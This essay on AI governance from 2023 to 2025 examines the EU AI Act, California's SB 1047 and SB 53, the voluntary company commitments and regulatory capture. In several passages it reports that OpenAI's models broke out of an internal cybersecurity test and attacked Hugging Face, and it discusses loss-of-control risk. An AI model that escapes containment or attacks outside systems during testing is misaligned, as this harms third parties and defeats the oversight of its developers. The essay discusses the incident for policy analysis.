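# Whether ordinary governance kept pace with AI: the evidence from policymaking in 2023 to 2025

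## What it would mean for governance to keep pace

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, official tests and company promises through which societies try to control how firms build and use artificial intelligence. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, hardly any of it dealt specifically with the most capable AI models. Over the next three years, the White House collected safety promises from AI companies, the European Union adopted its AI Act, and the British and American governments set up bodies to test models. California's legislature passed two bills on advanced models; the governor vetoed one and signed the other. People who study AI risk disagree about whether institutions were doing their usual job or falling behind.

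The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the calmer view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call arms races "an old problem". They write that meatpacking, mining and steamboat companies once competed by cutting corners on safety, and that such races stop once regulation makes firms bear the cost. Their argument excludes military AI. They worry less about a race to develop models than about careless deployment, which they think each sector's regulators should handle.

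Bengio, Hinton and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from similar history in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). They saw pharmaceuticals, finance and nuclear energy as evidence that oversight works, but found AI governance far less developed. They noted that the world took decades to confront climate change, and that "for AI, decades could be too long". They thought unchecked AI development could end in mass loss of life or even human extinction, partly because governments lacked the institutions to prevent recklessness.

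Both camps think regulation can restrain a race, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow regulation is a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now. The camps disagree about how much time there is. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and they recommend continuing to watch the adoption rate. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that advanced AI will not be slow to spread and that society cannot leave less immediate risks for later. If it is right, an institution that works at its normal speed could still act too late.

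Ordinary governance here means legislation, regulation, standards, courts and public inspection as they work for other technologies, without emergency powers or new kinds of institution. Kapoor and Narayanan describe extraordinary measures in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Such a measure restricts conduct because of harm that people anticipate but have not yet seen, burdens actors who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process by emergency declaration or executive order. They treat the distinction as a matter of degree. On their scale, a law that makes developers assess catastrophic risks is not perfectly ordinary, since it is precautionary and burdens the toolmaker. But it is more ordinary than extraordinary, because it goes through a legislature and makers of aircraft and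 medical devices have comparable duties.

### What the rules apply to

Most of the disputed rules apply to models. A model is the trained program underneath a product, as GPT-4 was underneath Microsoft's Bing. Under the definitions that accompany *Article 51* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a model is "general-purpose" if it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and developers can build it into many other products. Marcelin (2026) gives GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament.

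Lawmakers rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to classify AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10^23 operations that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. Above 10^25 operations, a hundred times more, EU law presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and poses systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The Commission includes loss of control over the model among these risks. A provider may contest the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

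One practical advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can predict when a model will cross it. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Compute is still only a rough proxy for capability.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, but definitions differ in whether they adjust as models improve. The companies' 2023 promises to the White House covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as quoted in Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, so the threshold rises with the frontier. California's 2025 law, SB 53, sets a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a state department can recommend a new definition, but only the legislature can adopt it.

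A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Many frameworks contain if-then commitments, such as restricting access or adding safeguards if a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. SB 53 requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to do so every year.

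### Four things to check

"Keeping pace" can mean almost anything until someone says what has to be in place. For any given harm, one can check:

- whether a rule exists;
- whether someone has the power to enforce it;
- whether the enforcer has the staff and the access to use that power;
- whether the rule covers the harms that occur.

The Ada Lovelace Institute used a similar list in July 2023, when it judged the British government's plans by coverage, capability and urgency in *Regulating AI in the UK*. It counted both legal powers and money as part of capability. The two are better kept separate, because a legislature can grant a power and then fail to fund its use. The institute noted that regulators of nuclear power, aviation or medicines each year receive tens of millions of pounds or more, and it expected AI to need similar funding. In their 2023 paper, Bengio and colleagues called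 for institutions with technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly, and thought that almost no policy plan of the time would give them enough money or talent.

Regulators need access to models and information about them as much as they need staff. A developer knows what data it used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but outsiders often know none of this. An inspector who cannot examine the model has to rely on what the company says about it.

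A government can meet one of these conditions and miss another. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission scheduled enforcement by fines for 2 August 2026, leaving the duties without their main sanction for a year. Coverage can fail even when the rule, the power to enforce it and the staff are in place. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, defined by outcomes such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion in damage, expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model's escape from its developer's control. A gang that used a frontier model to defraud pensioners of $200 million would do great harm but fall well outside that definition.

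Lag is the time from when a technology can first cause a harm to when the rule, the power to enforce it and the staff to do so are all in place. Its length depends heavily on when one thinks the danger began. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 safety report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If the danger began then, the EU's rule arrived in the same year and the fines about a year later. Someone who thinks the danger began in 2023, or has not begun yet, will get a different lag for the same statute.

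A short lag is not always a good sign, because a hasty rule can miss the actual harm. The 2026 safety report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed.

### Four readings of the record

On the most favourable reading, institutions are adapting to AI much as they did to earlier technologies. Companies make promises, legislators turn the workable ones into law, and regulators enforce the law and fix it when something goes wrong. The process is slow and untidy, but it eventually works. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 in roughly these terms, as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into rules the state can monitor and enforce.

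An opposing view is that institutions lag behind technology. Specialists in technology policy call this the "pacing problem", which *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) describes as the difficulty of getting governance to keep up with the deployment of new technologies. Developers know more than the people who govern them, and governments have to anticipate effects before they become expensive and difficult to shape. The mismatch is stark with AI because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years.

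The next candidate is regulatory capture, a charge that people make rather freely. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the term for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. They argue that establishing capture requires stating the public interest in a form that others could refute, showing that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and showing that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Companies' approval of a rule doesn't prove capture, because a good rule can suit them too.

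Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces a rule's benefit but does not eliminate it. They suspect that some weak capture is fairly common. A weakly captured AI law would still be worth having, though calling it captured can obscure that.

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's, as when US federal law displaces state law. It counts as a failure to keep pace only if nothing comparable replaces the displaced law. A federal statute that preempted California's law but was just as strict would leave the public no less protected.

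| Reading | What one would expect to observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting | Promises become law, deadlines hold, regulators use their powers, and rules change after incidents | Powers stay unused; the same failure recurs and the rules stay as they were |
| Lagging | Rules, powers or staff arrive after the harms they address; definitions go out of date | Staffed enforcers with binding rules are in place before serious harm |
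| Captured | Provisions vanish after companies work against them, with no good public reason; enforcement is soft | Cuts trace back to independent advice or real defects; strong rules pass over industry's objections |
| Preempted | States legislate, and the federal government blocks their laws without a substitute | State laws stay in force, or a federal rule of similar strength replaces them |

More than one of these readings can be true at once. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Analysts at the California State Assembly described its 2025 successor, SB 53, as "much narrower than its predecessor". The state therefore got its law a year later and with less in it, and a federal override could still cancel what was left. But these facts also fit the reading that governance was adapting, because Newsom convened an expert working group after the veto, and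 SB 53 was meant to implement its recommendations. To tell whether a bill shrank because of learning or capture, one has to find out who wanted each cut and why.

Reducing lag can also increase the risk of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that favour capture, all of them present in AI, and warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may expose it to capture. Legislating faster does not solve the problem if only the companies have a draft ready.

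### Four cases, July 2023 to December 2025

The EU AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models and extra duties on those whose models pose systemic risk. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce these duties. To show that they comply, providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice or use other adequate means.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both California bills. SB 1047 would have required, among other things, a means of shutting a model down and yearly outside audits, while SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), from the law firm Goodwin, calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States.

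On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments on safety testing, security and openness from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No law obliged the companies to keep them. Ee and O'Brien questioned at the time how much force the commitments would have without legislation.

The safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that Britain set one up after ChatGPT raised doubts about the country's light-touch approach. It is now called the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their record is evidence about whether a state can find out for itself what a model can do.

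Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this choice. In their view, people who call AI a "wild west" focus too narrowly on rules for models and overlook the strict rules that already apply in most high-risk sectors, whether or not anyone uses AI. That is a fair point about aircraft or self-driving cars, which the four cases leave untested. The cases test the claim where it is hardest to defend. The catastrophic risks in dispute come from the most capable models, and the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that regulators who look at a technology only where people use it may struggle to reach the developers upstream.

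| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launches its AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | Second summit, in Seoul |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| February 2025 | Third summit, in Paris |
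| June 2025 | California's working group publishes its final report |
| July 2025 | Independent experts submit the EU's Code of Practice; the US Senate strips a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| 2 August 2025 | The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes amendments to the AI Act |
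| December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws |

The period began with the companies' promises to the White House, an early policy response to the boom that ChatGPT set off, and ended with the first binding rules on the most capable models in Europe and the United States. By the end of 2025, those rules had had little time to take effect. SB 53 came into force only on 1 January 2026, EU fines could not begin until that August, and models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A verdict at the end of 2025 would have relied largely on what the rules said, so the events of 2026, when regulators first had powers to use and serious incidents to use them on, also count as evidence of how well lawmakers had done their work.

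## The case that institutions are adapting normally

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think AI is a minor invention. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they put it in the same class as electricity and the internet, which they also call normal. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had to explain to readers that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. They mean that AI will change society over decades, through people and organisations that have time to respond. Joined to the work of others who prefer light early rules, their case for patience runs roughly like this:

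- AI does good and harm mainly when people use it, and use spreads much more slowly than capabilities grow, so institutions have time.
- Rules that legislators write before anyone has seen the harm are often wrong.
- Society does better to strengthen its defences, collect evidence and tighten the rules step by step than to legislate against speculative dangers.

Anyone who accepts all of this can look at California's vetoed bill, and the narrower law that followed, and see policymaking in good order.

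This case is compatible with some regulation. A review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss each other's work, points out that the argument does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor want transparency duties, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they expect to help however AI develops.

### How slowly AI spreads

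Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and adoption of AI into four steps, each with its own speed limit: inventing a method, building products with it, deciding to use a product, and spreading that use through society. Some of their best evidence concerns software that helps institutions make decisions about people by predicting how they will fare or behave. They compiled about 50 such applications, including the prediction of crime and of child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques and that safety was a major reason. For example, the company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in testing because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

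"AI as Normal Technology" argues that everyday use of AI grows slowly. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The paper compares AI to electricity, which barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it.

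Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that this evidence comes from the most cautious users, while the least cautious will set the pace. They write that there are still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this adoption happened without an institutional decision.

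The two sides are partly counting different things. A doctor who asks ChatGPT one question a month counts as a user in the 76% but adds almost nothing to a tally of working hours. But the reply weakens the argument about governance more than the forecast about the economy. Some of the slowness that Narayanan and Kapoor found comes from controls like a health regulator's power to delay a hospital's purchase of a prediction tool, and the regulator has no similar power over a doctor who uses ChatGPT on a phone.

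Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It still says that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy.

The two rely on diffusion for only part of their argument. In their May 2026 essay on extraordinary intervention, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they use it to explain why the labour market will change slowly. A law firm, for example, may need years to reorganise around AI. They treat misuse differently, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal gang can start using a model on the day it comes out, so how much time there is depends on whether defenders keep up.

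### Whether early rules go wrong

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, an early rule can go wrong in several ways. It may treat all of insurance or hiring as high-risk, even though tasks within one field can range from making decisions about people to reading scanned text. It may hold the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for risks that depend on how someone else deploys it. Or it may classify decisions only as fully automated or not, which gives firms little reason to try forms of oversight in between.

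Their 2026 essay adds two historical examples. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of software for encryption, which online banking now depends on, and proposed back doors into private communications. Court rulings and executive action later rolled the restrictions back.

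These cases show that first attempts are often bad, but they are weaker evidence that bad rules last, because legislators fixed one before passing it, and courts and officials undid the other. If institutions can correct an overreaching rule, passing one early does less harm than the argument implies.

Worry about overreach also drove opposition to SB 1047. Narayanan and Kapoor write that some opponents were companies protecting their own interests, but others were scholars and advocates of progress, many of whom thought the bill's justification would convince only people who already shared its premises. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

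Others had reached similar conclusions by different reasoning. In a study for the R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer referred to "so-called" existential risks and stressed the ethical norms that professional and non-governmental bodies had already developed for algorithms. The policy writer Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 and later joined the advisory group for Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53. Someone who shares these objections can regard the veto as evidence that institutions were working well, because it stopped a bill whose premises were disputed, and a law that some former opponents could work with took its place.

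But a legislature that followed the liberal principle and waited for agreement could never act before the first disaster, because reasonable people can always doubt an unprecedented harm until it happens. It has also become harder to argue that SB 1047 was premature. In July 2026, less than two years after the veto, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked another company. A law on dangers of that general kind would have been only slightly early, though this doesn't show that SB 1047 would have prevented the incident.

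### Light rules first, stricter rules later

Singer and colleagues defend an approach called "trust but verify" as a way out of the evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers risk legislating too early or too late. They trace the approach to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom's expert group published in June 2025.

The idea is to start with a light law that mainly produces information. SB 53 lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. It also gives public bodies powers to check what the companies say. Legislators can then write the next law knowing more about which dangers are real and which precautions work. Singer and colleagues say SB 53 should not be the final step. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure the government receives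 enough information on serious incidents. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, which supports the view that institutions learn from one another.

The plan works only if the evidence arrives while the harm is still small enough to repair. The attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed, is mixed evidence that this will happen. OpenAI described the attack publicly and gave information about it to three researchers from the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research, who published a 91-page report. But as Platformer noted, OpenAI was not required to make so much detail public. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack*, a LessWrong post, attributes the discovery partly to luck, since Hugging Face had gone public and OpenAI probably felt forced to follow. OpenAI might not have disclosed an incident with no outside victim.

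The plan also depends on legislators taking the next step. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. After the attack, Alexander called the news from Washington "surprisingly good" in *The Hugging Face Incident*, published on Astral Codex Ten. Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had revised their AI bill to require incident reports, audits and safety cases, in which a developer explains why it believes a model is safe. Alexander is a critic of the normal view, so his approval carries some weight. He also warned that it might be too soon to credit the attack for the change, and the bill will not bind anyone unless it passes.

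### Repairing harm instead of restricting models

Kapoor and Narayanan use "resilience" to mean a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who has powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions therefore delay the spread of powerful AI only briefly, and a society that relies on them has few other defenses when they fail.

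They use fraudulent email to show how they would divide the work. A model asked for a persuasive message has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud wherever the text came from. They draw a similar lesson from software that finds security flaws automatically. This software has long worked on a scale no human can match, and anyone could download it, yet it became central to defence, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems under test. Earlier shifts of this kind were painful, and they admit that for a brief period 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

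Some of what happened at Hugging Face fits this account. According to Scientific American, the company said its own AI had been integral to detecting and investigating the breach. But Hugging Face is a technology company, and few schools could have responded the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that lack good defences.

Resilience also requires a lot of government. Legislatures have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to build early warning systems and get information quickly to the people who need it. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent at this set of tasks", which they blame on accumulated veto points and excessive procedure. Restricting a handful of AI companies would need far less coordination, which they think is one reason politicians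 find it tempting.

Kapoor and Narayanan, the best-known defenders of the normal view, recommend ordinary governance but don't claim that it is going well. Their position has moved further in that direction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They still regard institutions as a source of stability, but think they need serious reform. Their description of the present is close to the view that institutions lag, and the disagreement is more about the remedy.

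### Harm from inside a laboratory

In the AI Futures Project's most important objection, Alexander and colleagues argue that worries about slow diffusion mostly do not apply to the AI companies themselves. These companies face little regulation, their staff are very good at using AI, and little stops them from using a new model immediately. The AI Futures Project expects them to use AI to speed up AI research until capabilities reach extreme levels, possibly before most of the economy has adapted to the previous generation.

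That outcome is still a forecast, but a smaller harm from inside an AI lab has already occurred. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity tests. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the attack inevitable and said it exposed a "huge blind spot in AI policy" (Toner, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*).

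Narayanan and Kapoor state outright that risk arises mainly from deployment, and conclude that the speed of progress in AI methods is "not directly relevant" to AI's impacts. That premise fails in the Hugging Face case. Even if diffusion is as slow as they think, it would not have helped Hugging Face, because the models did the damage before they had reached any customer. No hospital or bank was using them in the attack, so no sector's regulator could step in.

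Narayanan and Kapoor's related argument about trust also fails. They expect people to notice a badly behaved system in less critical settings, long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. But testing in such a setting protects the public only if the laboratory can contain the system, and OpenAI's models reached the outside world during a test.

A defender of the normal view can answer that complicated systems go wrong and people then fix them. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) puts the attack in a familiar category. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, tightly connected systems will produce however careful their operators are. The term is less comforting than it sounds, because Perrow thought society should abandon nuclear power, where accidents could be catastrophic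 and no design could rule them out.

The argument for resilience holds up better. Hugging Face's defences did not depend on where the attack came from, and stronger defences would help against both criminals and escaped models. But after a laboratory incident, no one can be sure there will be years to build them.

### What would show the view to be wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor have said more than most writers about what would change their minds. In late 2025 they signed a joint statement with their best-known opponents, who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities then grow explosively. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that if companies develop and deploy it within a decade, the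 view of AI as normal technology "has failed and/or is no longer useful". They also agree that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic, and that information about capabilities and safety incidents has to leave the companies quickly. These last two points are hard to reconcile with the idea that development matters little until deployment.

Proponents of the framework now watch most closely for recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test for it by asking AI agents to do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. The team plans to repeat the test as models improve, and a series of acceptances would count against the framework.

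Benchmark scores, by contrast, will not decide the question, because the joint statement already allowed that AI might outscore the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests reveal little about real work. They would give more weight to rapid adoption in consequential tasks, or to AI that clearly beat trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. A commenter on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports, second-hand, that Narayanan would significantly revise his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

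One of their shared expectations has already become harder to defend. The joint statement said that AI short of strong AGI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues wrote a newsletter post about Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system. They criticised the company's evidence but accepted that agents could work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. The signatories also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That now looks less likely to hold, given the "striking advances" in mathematics that Singer and colleagues describe.

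In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan told policymakers that they could invest heavily in resilience now or be forced later into extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well. That choice provides the clearest test of whether institutions are adapting normally. If governments leave hospitals and power grids poorly defended and then resort to emergency powers after an attack, ordinary governance will have failed by its own advocates' standard.

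## The case that they are late, captured or overridden

Some critics of ordinary governance think institutions are too slow. Others think that companies bend the rules in their own favour, or that higher levels of government cancel what lower ones pass. These complaints rest on different evidence, and answering one may not answer the others.

### Too early to know, too late to change

Lawyers who study the pacing problem say the gap between technology and law is widening because technology is speeding up while law is, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to revise old rules, and courts take years. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to block its start-up because they feared it could destroy the Earth. The court refused an interim order, and a spokesperson said a ruling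 on the merits could take several years.

Faster courts would solve only part of the problem. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a dilemma that even a quick legislature would face. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify restricting it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). A city that has built its suburbs around the car, for example, cannot easily switch to trams. The "evidence dilemma" in the 2026 safety report is much the same problem.

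Genus and Stirling complain that people cite Collingridge's dilemma more than they engage with his arguments. He thought societies could still control technology, and he advised them to keep several technical options open, prefer decisions they can correct, and choose technologies that still perform tolerably after a mistake. He thought that many small units left a society more choices than a few very large ones that depended on specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI does badly by that standard, since a few developers train the most powerful models on billion-dollar supercomputers.

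Bengio and colleagues reported in a 2023 paper that, each year, investment in training the leading models was tripling, AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Together, those rates imply about ten times as much effective computation each year. A law that took three years to pass would then apply to models trained with roughly a thousand times more effective computation than the ones its drafters had studied. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, but few legislatures have had to regulate anything that changes so fast. Even the people who summarise the evidence have trouble keeping up. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains why they had to update their first safety report before the next edition was due.

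The 2023 paper describes both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. New capabilities emerge without anyone programming them, and developers often discover them only after release. Competition may push companies, governments and armies to rely on AI and cut back on expensive human checking, which would make it harder to change course later. The paper also warns of an irreversible loss of control.

Bengio and colleagues propose rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. Strict requirements apply if progress is fast and relax if it slows. This is a clever response to Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators can act early without agreeing on how quickly AI will advance. But the rules depend on tests, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a test can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out, so a rule can start to apply too late. They want large safety margins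 for this reason, and they would make developers prove that their plans keep risk acceptable.

The best reply is that governments regulated most technologies late, and most societies coped. Carpenter and Moss credit regulation and politics with safer food and roads, more secure bank accounts, and cleaner air and water. Legislators did not need to foresee every harm to reduce it. Collingridge himself allowed that experience with similar decisions can help a society avoid big mistakes with a technology it does not yet understand.

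This argument is convincing for harms that come as a series of small accidents, because legislators can learn from each one and have time to act on it. It is much less reassuring about a harm that is enormous the first time it happens. The cases where governance "coped" also include many deaths that earlier rules could have prevented.

### When someone already knows the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes the stronger claim that institutions fail even when someone already knows what to do, an idea often called civilizational inadequacy. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* is about when a person can expect to do better than established experts and institutions.

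Yudkowsky sorts the causes of failure into three groups. The people who decide may gain nothing from doing the right thing. They may be unable to tell which of their hundreds of advisers is correct. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that they would all be better off leaving, but that nobody gains by leaving unless the others do too. Companies in a race can be stuck this way if each would prefer to slow down but expects to lose its place by going first.

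One of his main examples is the intravenous feeding of infants who cannot digest food. In the figures he quotes, 18 of 49 infants on the standard soybean-oil formula died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 who received fish oil. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital could provide the better formula, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines. Yudkowsky argues that doctors, regulators and researchers each responded to their own incentives and together kept the worse formula in use, though none of them wanted infants to die.

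His other examples are less bleak or less well established. He used to cite infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins. These infections killed 60,000 American patients a year, although a five-item checklist could prevent at least half of the infections. The correction came shamefully late, but when he looked again in 2015, hospitals were adopting such precautions and infections had fallen by 43%.

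Yudkowsky had also written that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy before 2013 cost the country trillions of dollars, and that a well-read amateur could see the mistake. Matthew Barnett disputed this in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, because Japan's economy showed no improvement on that scale after the bank changed course. Barnett agrees with most of the book's main claims. Yudkowsky had relied on the analysis of the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks the new policy helped but calls the figure excessive. The dispute illustrates a difficulty for the whole argument, since an official who ignores a confident outsider may be failing to act on a known answer, or may be right that nobody knows the answer yet.

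In AI policy, the charge is most plausible where opposing camps want the same measures. One example is the lack of federal action on transparency and auditing, which Kapoor and Narayanan conceded. Collingridge's dilemma does not explain this inaction, because legislators don't need to know how dangerous AI will become to adopt either measure.

### What it takes to prove capture

A legislature can be slow without anyone benefiting, but theorists of capture look for a beneficiary. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests. An industry can seek money from the state, but also barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products and help with fixing prices. Stigler thought firms would often prefer barriers to money, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. He noted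 that the American aviation regulator had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

To test his theory, Stigler compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers wanted to use heavy trucks, while railways wanted low limits where trucks threatened them most, on short journeys. As he expected, states allowed heavier trucks where farms had more trucks and where the average rail journey was longer. They also allowed heavier trucks where roads were better, a factor he included because the public would worry about damage to highways. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result is good evidence that interests shape rules, but the link with road quality suggests that the public interest counted too.

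In his view, voters do not stop this because voting on every issue would be impractical, so they have to choose representatives and give them wide discretion. That gives an industry that cares intensely about one rule a chance to influence it. A retrospective in ProMarket nevertheless puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and singles out the article's most famous line.

Carpenter and Moss object that Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects. Every regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They also reject a letter that scholars have long quoted as proof of capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that regulated railways, because the commission would come to share the railways' view. The letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture.

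Their three-part test starts from a public-interest baseline and is so demanding that even airline regulation, which they consider perhaps the closest American case, does not clearly meet it. They accept that they may miss some real capture, and they consider false accusations the more common error.

The baseline is especially troublesome for AI. In another ProMarket article, Carpenter suggests deriving the public interest from statutes that a legislature has passed and courts have upheld. That would work for enforcement: if the AI Office treated a company leniently, one could compare the office's conduct with the AI Act. It wouldn't work for a bill that is narrowed before a vote, because there is no statute yet to compare it with. Much of the argument about AI policy from 2023 to 2025 was about what the first statutes should contain.

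Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive capture", in which firms reduce their costs by weakening a rule, its application or its enforcement. Stigler's theory largely neglected this form. A company may therefore be attempting capture whether it lobbies for a licence its rivals cannot afford or for no licence at all.

### Seventeen interviews about influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, provides the most useful evidence on how AI companies exert influence. The researchers conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four interviews in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose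 models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would lose a race with China; promoting companies' own practices as the default |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, lobbying through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories; supplying computing power; promoting sympathetic researchers |
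| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of models and training data; publicising favourable uses |
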